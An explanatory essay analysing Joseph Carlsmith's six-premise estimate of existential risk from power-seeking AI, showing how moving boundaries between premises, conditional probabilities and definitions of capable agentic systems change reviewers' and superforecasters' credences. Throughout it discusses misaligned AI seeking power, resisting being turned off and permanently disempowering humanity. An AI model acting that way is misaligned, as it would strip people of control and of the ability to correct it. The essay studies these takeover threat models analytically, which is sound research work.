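# How the boundaries between premises change estimates of existential risk from AI

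## What are the six premises, and who has put numbers on them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Estimates range from a tiny fraction of one percent to near certainty. There are no past cases to count, so estimates have to come from an argument about how such a catastrophe would happen. A common method is to split that argument into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities.

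The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI safety. The report has six premises, and its original version gives a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. When Carlsmith opened the draft to public comment, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as rough, unstable, and his own rather than Open Philanthropy's.

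The meaning of the 5% depends on where each premise ends and the next begins. Suppose a company uses a dangerous model for its own research and never sells it. Any damage the model does falls under the fourth premise if internal use counts as deployment, but may fall outside the argument altogether if it doesn't. A person could switch between these readings and report a different probability without changing any belief about what will happen.

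### The argument

Carlsmith is concerned with AI agents, systems that make plans in pursuit of an objective. More money, computing power or influence will often help such a system, almost whatever its objective is. If the objective is not the one its designers wanted, the system may try to gain or keep power in ways they did not intend, which is called misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but, unlike a capable agent, does not try to spread or work against the people who want to stop it.

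Carlsmith calls the systems he is concerned with APS systems, for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, they make and carry out plans, and they have a fairly accurate picture of what power would do for those plans. The short names for the premises below are from his later comparison of his numbers with other people's. The argument runs as follows, with everything happening by 2070.

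1. Timelines: it becomes possible, and financially feasible, to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: APS systems that would stay free of misaligned power-seeking if deployed are much harder to develop than APS systems that would engage in it but still look, at least superficially, attractive to deploy.
4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together doing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
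5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales up, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and so could a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control of it. Carlsmith includes the sixth premise because someone might deny that the second case qualifies.

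### The numbers

Carlsmith attached a credence to each premise. A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true: someone with a credence of 65% in a claim is about as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 65 red balls in every hundred. From the second premise onwards his credences are also conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities on the assumption that certain other claims are true. The usual notation for "the probability of 2 given 1" is P(2 | 1), and the probability that both hold is

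P(1 and 2) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) = 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52.

Each further premise multiplies the result again, always on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith's estimate may be easier to follow as a count. We start with 1,000 imagined futures, distributed according to his credences, and at each premise we remove those in which that premise is false.

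| Premise | Carlsmith's credence, given the earlier premises | Futures that drop out | Futures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 350 | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 130 | 520 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 312 | 208 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 73 | 135 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 81 | 54 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 3 | 51 |

So all six premises hold in 51 of the 1,000 futures, or about 5%. Some of the other 949 could still contain a catastrophe with another cause, and Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit his premises.

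It is easy to forget that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty is the share of the 520 futures with feasible, strongly wanted APS systems in which alignment proves hard in the sense of the third premise, not his overall probability that alignment will prove hard. The difference is even clearer for Disempowerment. Carlsmith's chance of reaching it from the start of the chain is 54 in 1,000. But a person answering the fifth premise has to imagine that misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and then estimate the chance that things get that much worse. Carlsmith says 40% because he thinks that in such a world "things are looking dire". Someone who gave a general hunch about AI takeover instead would be answering a different question, and multiplying that answer by the earlier probabilities would count the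 same doubts twice.

The premises do not need to be independent of one another. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

Carlsmith supports his credences with very different amounts of argument, and concentrates on the middle four premises. He does not defend the 65% for Timelines in the report. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy research, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about Catastrophe.

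For Incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want done, but he leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead. He is torn on Alignment Difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever input it received, but the premise covers only the inputs that a deployed system would meet, and he finds that difficulty much harder to judge. He gives High-Impact Failures 65% because many developers, some of them careless, would face strong temptations, but he also expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. He gives Disempowerment only 40%, again because he hopes people would correct the problem.

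### Later figures

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his total had risen above 10%. The six credences printed in the report are still those of April 2021, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Raising either Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment from 40% to about 78% would be enough to bring the product to 10%. Raising Timelines alone, the first premise, to 100% would bring it to only 7.9%.

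A shorter version of the report followed, written for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The passage that Carlsmith (2023) quoted in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* again gives a figure greater than 10%, but now for the chance that he will live to see AI systems permanently and involuntarily disempower the human species. This changes the period to his lifetime and drops the sixth premise. In November 2025, as he left for a job at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he sees a "double-digit" chance of humanity losing its whole future to the technology such companies are building. He gives no end date or premises for that figure.

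Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% seems to be a real change of mind, because he said so and kept the event and the date fixed. The later, higher figures don't establish a continuing trend, since they are compatible with either a further rise or no change since 2022.

### Why he split the argument, and what he warned about

Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Two people whose overall estimates are 5% and 50% can compare their probabilities for each of the six premises, and may find that nearly all of the difference comes from one of them, such as whether people would catch and correct a failing system in time. He also says that these six "chunks" feel roughly right to him as a way to divide up his own uncertainty, and that he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century,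 if he learned that one of them was false.

But he told readers to treat the results as very tentative. The product of his probabilities ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind.

More important for the boundaries, Carlsmith does not think he stated the premises precisely enough for real forecasting, such as in a prediction market. He encouraged others to write sharper versions, but noted that an overly precise version can artificially narrow the set of scenarios it covers. In a footnote he conceded that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". One person can at least interpret the premises consistently. Carlsmith also thought the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous than the steps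 leading to it, which suggests that disagreement about the total is better evidence of a real difference in outlook than disagreement about any one premise.

A small change in wording can produce the kind of mismatch he had in mind. In the report's introduction, the second premise is about incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the later section that gives the 80% figure, it is about incentives to build them. Carlsmith may not have intended the difference, but a reader who expects laboratories to build such systems without deploying them would have to give the two versions different probabilities.

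Paraphrase does the same thing on a larger scale. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary on the web forum LessWrong, turns the third premise into a comparison between aligned systems and ones that "just seem aligned". Carlsmith's comparison also includes systems that a developer deploys while knowing or suspecting they are misaligned, because the profits or pressure from competitors are too great to resist. Someone working from the summary would leave those systems out, and should therefore give a somewhat lower probability for a premise with the same name.

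### Who else has put numbers on the premises

Open Philanthropy began the first round of reviews in 2021. One reviewer's completed form, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), shows how it worked. Reviewers read the report and answered a set of questions, briefly if they liked, and could also comment on a copy of the draft. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith by default so he could improve the next version. It later published the reviews, some replies from Carlsmith, and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections.

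Twelve reviewers appear in that public round. Besides Aschenbrenner, they include the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo; David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of arguments for existential risk; and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about AI. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, joined in 2022, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it.

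The twelve reviewers are not a representative sample of experts, so an average of their estimates is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Carlsmith has explained that Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected well-developed disagreement, in either direction, and wanted to hear the best objections. Others were thoughtful people from different backgrounds, and some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Open Philanthropy did not prioritise finding out what mainstream machine-learning researchers thought. The reviews are much more useful for seeing how different people interpret and assess the same six premises.

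The second round used superforecasters, who had no particular stake in the subject but had a strong measured record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. They worked with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the exchange collapsed. The contract, worth $231,000 according to Open Philanthropy, covered forecasts on the questions in Carlsmith's report, on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and on how likely it is to cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential.

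Good Judgment gave the survey to 21 superforecasters, some of whom it classed as AI experts. The form was very similar to the first one, with an added question about whether multiplying the six answers gave a different result from estimating the total directly. The forecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. More superforecasters added their own judgments there. The last updates were in May 2023, and Good Judgment published the results that October. The headline figures are medians of everyone's final forecasts.

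Both groups read a report that contains Carlsmith's own credences, and people's estimates tend to drift towards ones they have already seen. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside both groups, provides a small check on this. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, decided that he had set High-Impact Failures too low, and moved to about 4%. Shah had commented on earlier drafts and shares much of Carlsmith's outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

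### Where the lines could move

Six boundaries in Carlsmith's premises could reasonably be drawn differently. The first premise needs a threshold for how capable and how agentic a system has to be. The third needs a standard of alignment, which could cover every physically possible input or only those a system will in fact receive. Deployment could begin with a public release or with the first serious use inside the laboratory. Carlsmith sets the threshold for high-impact harm at a trillion dollars, though he introduces the figure with the word "say". Disempowerment requires a view of how much power people must lose and how many of them must lose it. Finally, the argument covers only the period up to 2070, a date Carlsmith picked because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether the claims come true.

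## What should happen to the total when a boundary moves?

The total should stay the same, as long as the boundary lies between two premises and the same futures still count as catastrophes. This follows from the rule that lets us multiply the six credences, but the six premises don't quite have the structure the proof requires.

### The chain rule

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible futures. Let A₁ be the set of futures in which Timelines is true, A₂ the set in which Timelines and Incentives are both true, and so on up to A₆, in which all six premises are true. These sets are nested, each inside the one before it, because adding a premise can only remove futures. A₆ is the target event, whose probability the whole chain should give.

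The probability of A₂ given A₁ is the share of A₁ that also lies in A₂, or P(A₂) / P(A₁). If we write every credence this way, the product of all six is

P(A₁) × P(A₂)/P(A₁) × P(A₃)/P(A₂) × P(A₄)/P(A₃) × P(A₅)/P(A₄) × P(A₆)/P(A₅) = P(A₆).

This is the chain rule. Every probability except the last appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels.

Now suppose someone reads the third premise differently and replaces A₃ with another set, B. The new set still lies inside A₂ and still contains A₄, and the later sets stay as they were. Only two factors involved A₃, and they become

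P(B)/P(A₂) × P(A₄)/P(B) = P(A₄)/P(A₂).

B also cancels out. Moving the boundary can change the credences for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures a great deal, but it can't change their product or the total. The same proof works for any other boundary in the middle of the chain.

With Carlsmith's numbers, the product of those two credences is 0.40 × 0.65 = 26%. Someone who shared all his beliefs about the future could report 40% and 65%, 70% and 37%, or even 100% and 26%, depending on how loosely they read the third premise. So two people who agree about everything that might happen can seem to disagree sharply about how hard alignment is.

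All of this needs conditional probabilities. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional claims. All six claims are still true in the same futures, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities may not give the probability that all six are true. If two claims each have an unconditional probability of 50%, the probability that both are true could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how they are related.

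### A looser reading of Alignment Difficulty

A reader could share Carlsmith's beliefs but accept a smaller gap in difficulty than the "much harder" in the third premise. The premise would then hold in 364 of the 520 futures that reach it (70%), instead of 208. This example assumes that in the 156 added futures, alignment is somewhat harder, developers do the extra work, and there are no further high-impact failures.

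The table shows each credence and the number of futures, out of the original 1,000, that remain after each premise.

| Premise | Original reading | Looser reading | Looser reading, later credences unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65%, 650 left | 65%, 650 left | 65%, 650 left |
| Incentives | 80%, 520 left | 80%, 520 left | 80%, 520 left |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40%, 208 left | 70%, 364 left | 70%, 364 left |
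| High-Impact Failures | 65%, 135 left | 37%, 135 left | 65%, 237 left |
| Disempowerment | 40%, 54 left | 40%, 54 left | 40%, 95 left |
| Catastrophe | 95%, 51 left | 95%, 51 left | 95%, 90 left |

The same 135 futures contain high-impact failures on either reading, but they are now 135 out of 364, so the credence for High-Impact Failures has to fall from 65% to about 37%. This makes sense because the truth of the third premise gives less reason to expect a disaster on the looser reading.

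If a reader raises Alignment Difficulty to 70% but leaves High-Impact Failures at 65%, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.0%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the world. The reader is in effect counting about 100 of the 156 added futures as containing a trillion dollars' worth of damage, although by assumption none of them do.

Reviewers could easily interpret a premise one way when estimating its probability and another way when conditioning on it. Their form asked for the probability of High-Impact Failures conditional on "ALIGNMENT DIFFICULTY above", so they had to remember what they had taken that premise to mean. Someone might have a moderate gap in difficulty in mind when answering the third premise, then imagine alignment being desperately hard when answering the fourth.

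Keeping High-Impact Failures at 65% would be right if 65% of the added futures also contained high-impact failures, but people corrected them all. Disempowerment should then fall from 40% to about 23%. The estimate to lower is the one for whichever premise rules out the added futures.

Later premises also might not remove all of the added futures. Suppose 10% of the 156 contain high-impact failures, and these go on to disempowerment and catastrophe at Carlsmith's rates. About six more futures then end up in the final set, and the total rises from 5.1% to 5.7%. The world is no more dangerous than before, because those six futures were already catastrophes. The original reading left them out because alignment wasn't hard enough in them.

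Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises. So if he loosened the premises but still counted only existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070, his total could rise to about 7% at most. Someone with his beliefs couldn't reach 9.0% just by counting the extra catastrophes.

### Telling the effects apart

Moving a boundary between premises can change the numbers in three ways. It can shift probability from one premise to another, which leaves the total unchanged. It can change which catastrophes count, in which case the total should change by exactly the probability of the futures that enter or leave the target event. Or it can change how a person judges, because a new question brings different scenarios to mind, and then the total changes even though the same futures count. Psychologists have studied this last effect in experiments on divided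 questions.

To separate these effects, we need one person with one body of evidence, who answers both versions. We then ask which futures fall under the target event in the new version but not the old one (the gained futures), and which fall under it only in the old version (the lost futures). The person estimates the probability of each group, and

new total − old total = P(gained) − P(lost) + remainder.

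If the remainder is zero, the change in which futures count explains the whole change in the total. If, in addition, no futures enter or leave, the total stays the same, and any differences among the six credences are just probability moving between premises. A nonzero remainder means that the person has judged the same futures differently or made a mistake in the conditioning or the arithmetic.

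The set of futures ending in catastrophe did not change for the reader who reached 9.0%, so the whole difference of 3.9 percentage points is remainder. When six more futures ended in catastrophe, those six accounted for the entire rise of 0.6 points.

A remainder isn't always a mistake, since someone answering a new question may notice a danger or safeguard they had overlooked. One way to check is to let the person revise their old answers too. If the two versions then agree, apart from any futures that the new boundary adds or removes, the person has probably changed their mind about the risk. If the two totals are still incompatible, the wording is affecting their judgement.

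One weakness of the test is that it needs an extra estimate, the probability of the gained and lost futures, which the wording could also affect. The test is also hard to use on published reviews, because most people answered only one version, and their answers can differ because of their beliefs as well as their readings.

The appendix to Carlsmith's report allows a rough version of the test on Carlsmith himself, because it compresses his argument into three premises: it becomes feasible to build APS systems (65%), alignment is much harder in his sense (35%), and deployed, misaligned systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

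The 35% for alignment is lower than the 40% in the longer argument because it no longer assumes strong incentives. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to have more trouble looking attractive to deploy when nobody has much reason to build them. We can work out what he must believe about that case. If x is the probability of Alignment Difficulty without strong incentives, then

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x,

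so x = 15%. The change from 40% to 35% is therefore no sign of greater optimism about alignment.

The three credences multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the original six. The shorter version should give at least as high a total, because every catastrophe that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, and the shorter version can also include catastrophes without strong incentives. But Carlsmith was clearly using round numbers, and a final credence of 23% instead of 20% would have raised the total above 5.1%.

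Carlsmith also rewrote both versions in positive terms, as ways for people to avoid the catastrophe. In the six-premise version he replaced each credence with its complement, so a 65% chance that APS systems will be feasible became a 35% chance that they won't be. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe then comes from adding the shares of all futures that escape at each step, instead of multiplying. These are the futures that drop out of the original chain, 949 in every 1,000, so the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is still about 95%.

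The agreement between his answers is only weak evidence that wording doesn't affect his judgement. He tried to make them consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much to reduce framing effects, because he was already used to thinking in six premises.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares answered the three-premise version with 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77% overall. His 95% for alignment is conditional only on Timelines, whereas reviewers using the standard form were also asked to assume strong incentives. The difference hardly matters here, because the extra condition changed Carlsmith's own answer by only five points, and Soares's answer could rise by at most five.

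Moving the boundaries between premises wouldn't change a perfectly consistent person's total, provided the target event stayed fixed. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith nevertheless argues that it takes some skill to divide an argument "at the joints". He thinks a good division turns the factors that link the premises into premises of their own. For instance, if a politician's talent for campaigning affects every step towards a nomination, it helps to ask about the talent directly. This is good advice about human judgement, and it's compatible with the chain rule. People may handle the connections between premises better when they can see what causes them.

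### Why the premises are not strictly nested

Some premises don't describe anything that happens. Alignment Difficulty compares two difficulties, Incentives describes a situation that developers face, and Catastrophe is partly a judgement about value. This alone doesn't invalidate the proof, because "the futures in which aligned systems are much harder to build" could still be a well-defined set.

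But the set may have no definite edge. Nobody has said how much harder counts as "much harder". The comparison also includes systems that nobody ever builds, and depends on how systems would behave in circumstances they never meet. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in a complete history of the world up to 2070 and still disagree about whether the third premise had been true.

One careful person can pick any reasonable reading of a vague premise, stick to it in every later answer, and get the same total, as long as the target event is clear enough and doesn't depend on the reading chosen. The vagueness matters more when someone combines credences from different people. If we took 70% for Alignment Difficulty from a loose reader and 65% for High-Impact Failures from a strict one, we could get a total of 9.0% even though both of them believe 5.1%. Readers can safely swap in their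 own figure for Timelines, as Carlsmith suggests, only if they mean the same thing by APS systems as he does and don't expect the systems' arrival date to affect the later premises.

Also, not all the premises are necessary for the outcome. Each of the nested sets A₁ to A₆ requires all the premises so far to be true, so the target event is "a catastrophe in which all six premises hold", which is narrower than "an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI". On their form, reviewers were to estimate the probability of the narrower event, a catastrophe from "scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". So a reviewer who reads Incentives more loosely may change the target event as well as the second credence.

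Carlsmith gives examples of catastrophes that the chain of premises doesn't cover. A developer might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy, or researchers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In his replies to Soares, he also mentions cases in which alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway". He doesn't think cases with weak incentives or easy alignment make up anywhere near half of the risk. But he says that basically any story of existential catastrophe implies the trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment, and he regards Timelines as close to a minimal requirement.

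This suggests that moving some boundaries is less likely to change the total than moving others. High-Impact Failures is mostly a stage on the way to disempowerment, so a modest change to the damage threshold should mainly move probability between the fourth and fifth premises. Incentives and Alignment Difficulty are better described as conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. Catastrophes can happen without them, so reading either premise more loosely or strictly is more likely to change which catastrophes are included in the total.

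Even the damage premise may not be necessary. Another of the twelve reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, found it hard to judge High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would rather have skipped High-Impact Failures, the fourth premise, and estimated disempowerment directly. His credences for the two premises were 50% and 30%, so if disempowerment always involves that much damage, his direct estimate should be 15%.

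But Carlsmith replied that AI systems could conceivably "outgrow" human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running their own successful economy and expanding into space much faster than people do. If Garfinkel gave disempowerment a 2% chance in futures without high-impact failures, his direct estimate should be 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 16%. His beliefs about AI would be the same, and the extra percentage point would come from futures that the fourth premise had excluded.

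## How capable and agentic must a system be to count?

The first premise, Timelines, depends on what Carlsmith means by an APS system. He sets three conditions, each of which can be read more or less strictly. The next three premises also mention APS systems, so changing the definition can affect the estimates for those premises as well as the forecast of when such systems will arrive.

### The three conditions

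Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, but it has to be good enough to automate the tasks more or less fully.

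"Some set of tasks" could mean one narrow skill or most of the work of a large company. Carlsmith accepts this imprecision and says he erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He wanted a condition that every dangerous system would meet, even if some harmless ones met it too. He hasn't heard of a good threshold that picks out all and only the dangerous systems, and he doubts there is one. If he had to be more precise, he would choose the point at which machines working alone can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before then.

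Carlsmith also avoids defining the systems by their effects. People often use "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Disempowering all of humanity would be a change of that size, but it is the outcome he is trying to forecast. Including it in the definition of the system would move most of the uncertainty in the later premises into the first one.

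The second condition is agentic planning, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system doesn't have to plan all the time, or keep any objective after it finishes a task. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. A system qualifies if we could predict its behaviour by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify just by writing it, because it may not be using the plan to choose its own actions.

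The third condition, strategic awareness, requires the models that the system plans with to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. As a rough guide, Carlsmith asks whether a system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge in its planning.

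Carlsmith includes the last two conditions because of how instrumental convergence works. Power is useful for almost any objective, but that gives a system a reason to seek power only if it plans and can tell how power would help its plans.

### Raising and lowering the bar

APS systems are feasible in 650 of Carlsmith's 1,000 imagined futures. Suppose a second reader has the same beliefs about the future but also counts weaker systems, and so finds feasible APS systems in 850. Suppose also that strong incentives and hard alignment are as common in the 200 added futures as in the original 650, but that the weaker systems never do a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

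A third reader sets a higher bar, which systems reach in only 400 futures. Systems that reach it are harder to align and more dangerous. We'll also assume that three of Carlsmith's 51 catastrophes come from systems below the bar.

| Premise | Carlsmith's bar | Lower bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65%, 650 left | 85%, 850 left | 40%, 400 left |
| Incentives | 80%, 520 left | 80%, 680 left | 80%, 320 left |
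| Alignment Difficulty | 40%, 208 left | 40%, 272 left | 50%, 160 left |
| High-Impact Failures | 65%, 135 left | 50%, 135 left | 75%, 120 left |
| Disempowerment | 40%, 54 left | 40%, 54 left | 42%, 50 left |
| Catastrophe | 95%, 51 left | 95%, 51 left | 95%, 48 left |

The second reader's lower bar raises the credence in Timelines and lowers the credence in High-Impact Failures, while the third reader's higher bar lowers the credence in Timelines and raises three of the later credences. The three readers' totals are 5.1%, 5.1% and 4.8%, and the three lost futures account for the whole difference. If the second and third readers had changed only their credence in Timelines, their totals would have been 6.7% and 3.2%.

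The example assumes that a lower bar leaves Alignment Difficulty true in all the futures where it was true before. That might be wrong, because Carlsmith doesn't specify which APS systems the premise compares. A future might contain weak ones that are easy to align and strong ones that are very hard to align. A reader who pictures the weak systems would call the premise false, and the estimate would then exclude that future even if a strong system later disempowered everyone. So lowering the bar could reduce the number of catastrophes the estimate covers.

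The wording of a threshold can also affect people's estimates. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey that asked AI experts how likely it was that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The median answer was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the researchers asked. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was only 3% or 10%. A 2023 survey found a similar gap. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the median date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The newsletter attributes the gap to the definition alone, but an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, and it is hard to see which occupations would survive if machines did every task better and more cheaply. The experts were probably giving different estimates for much the same future because it was described differently. Carlsmith calls the 2017 answers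 notably inconsistent and gives the exact numbers little weight.

### Rival definitions

Garfinkel thought "APS system" was a large improvement on terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but found the three-part definition inelegant. He suggested a single condition: the system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. A system that met this condition would have to plan, understand power, and be capable enough to get it. The definition also neatly describes the problem developers face, which is that they may have to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

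Carlsmith liked that description but had two objections to the definition. One was that it would include oracles, systems that can produce plans but don't use them to pursue objectives of their own.

His other objection has more effect on the probabilities. By the time APS systems arrive, companies and governments may have much better defences, perhaps with the help of other AI. A system that could have gained great power in 2021 might gain very little against them. Carlsmith measures capability against today's world so that this system still counts, and its failure to gain power lowers the credences for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. On Garfinkel's definition, the same system might not count, because it couldn't correctly predict that any action would give it lasting power. Good defences would then lower the credence for Timelines, and the credences for the later premises would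 have to be higher.

Garfinkel also worried about collections of modules, because the tasks on Carlsmith's list are mostly ones that no individual does alone. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many separate software tools. If AI takes over work like this, the "system" that does it may be more like a company than a mind, with many specialised parts and no single part that plans for the whole. Garfinkel suggested that Carlsmith's report focus on unified systems and treat modular ones as a secondary case.

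Garfinkel had good reasons to think the difference matters. In a modular system, the danger might come from how people connect the parts, and the training of each model might matter less. Studies of institutions could then be a better guide than comparisons with human evolution, and keeping people involved at key points would look more promising. Garfinkel was also generally more optimistic about power-seeking that emerges only from many systems interacting. Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is in some sense an agent, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very large human would often go wrong. But he added that a modular system could be as hard to understand as an institution while its parts remained as hard to understand as neural networks.

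This worry affects Incentives as well as Timelines, because Carlsmith's 20% doubt about Incentives comes mainly from narrow, specialised systems. His definition allows a group of systems to be an agentic planner even if none of its members is one. A reader who is more willing to treat a group as a single planner should therefore count more of that 20% as futures where Incentives is true. If Garfinkel is right that such groups are easier to control, that reader should also lower their estimate for Alignment Difficulty or High-Impact Failures.

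Soares mostly set Carlsmith's definition aside and used his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about. These systems "can carry out long and deep cognitive chains", enough to reach what he calls the Scary Stuff, such as nanotechnology that could kill everyone. He calls this concept broader than Carlsmith's, and in some ways it is, because he thinks strategic awareness matters much less and agentic planning is a much weaker condition. For Soares, any AI that can design a machine to do a particular job in the real world is already planning in pursuit of an objective, even if it only produces drawings for people to build from.

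Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether that kind of planning would lead a system to seek power. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it, and AlphaStar's clever strategies wouldn't carry over outside StarCraft. A system could perhaps be just as rigid and still design useful machines. Soares agreed that a rigid system able to build world-saving nanotechnology would be the best known way to save the world, but he doesn't expect it to be feasible.

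In capability, however, Soares seems to have the higher bar. A system could do scientific research better than any human and still be unable to kill everyone with nanotechnology. This higher bar may partly explain his 95% credences in hard alignment and in catastrophe, since both are easier to believe about systems this powerful. But it should also lower his credence in Timelines, which at 85% is well above Carlsmith's. Soares acknowledged that some of the apparent disagreement might come from the difference between the two concepts, but this can't explain most of it, because their totals are too far apart.

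### What the superforecasters' answers show

The forecasters also had trouble with strategic awareness. Lifland and Thorstad, two of the original reviewers, wanted a clearer account of it. On Good Judgment's panel, AI Expert #10 answered each question twice, once for each of two definitions of the term. The double answers distorted the panel's median, so Carlsmith averaged each pair. The averages are 91.5% for Timelines, 89% for Incentives, 49% for Alignment Difficulty, 0.054% for High-Impact Failures, 29% for Disempowerment and 78% for Catastrophe.

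These averages limit how far apart the original answers could have been. If two probabilities average 91.5%, neither can be below 83%, so this forecaster thought APS systems by 2070 were likely on both definitions. Neither answer for High-Impact Failures can have been higher than about 0.11%, so the forecaster thought a trillion dollars' worth of damage was extremely unlikely on either definition, even if alignment proved hard. The answers for Alignment Difficulty could have differed much more, with one as low as 0% and the other as high as 98%. The overall estimates average about 0.1%, so both were well below 1%. The choice of definition affected this forecaster's total far less than their near-certainty that AI wouldn't do so much damage.

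Averaging makes the six numbers less useful as a chain, because an average across two definitions isn't anyone's credence on either of them. If we average the lower-bar and higher-bar credences in the table above and multiply the results, we get 5.5%, which is more than the total on either bar.

Across the whole panel, the median forecast was 80% for APS systems by 2070 but only 40% for AGI. If one person held both views, they would give at least a 40% chance to APS systems being feasible without AGI, which is at least half of the 80% they give to Timelines. The share would be larger if AGI could also arrive without APS systems, for example if it didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness.

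Carlsmith considers the two forecasts compatible because their thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies such a large gap. The comparison suggests that many panel members had a fairly low bar in mind for APS systems. If so, we would expect them to give lower probabilities than Carlsmith for some of the later premises, and they did. But people who doubted that AI would cause a disaster would have done the same, so the lower probabilities aren't strong evidence about how the panel read the definition.

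Another group of superforecasters, in a separate project called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), gave even more varied answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, meaning a single system that passes a list of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Their forecast for transformative AI by 2070, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year, was only 3.8%. This last definition depends on AI's economic effect, so a forecaster could expect extremely capable systems and still give it a low probability.

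### Do today's systems already qualify?

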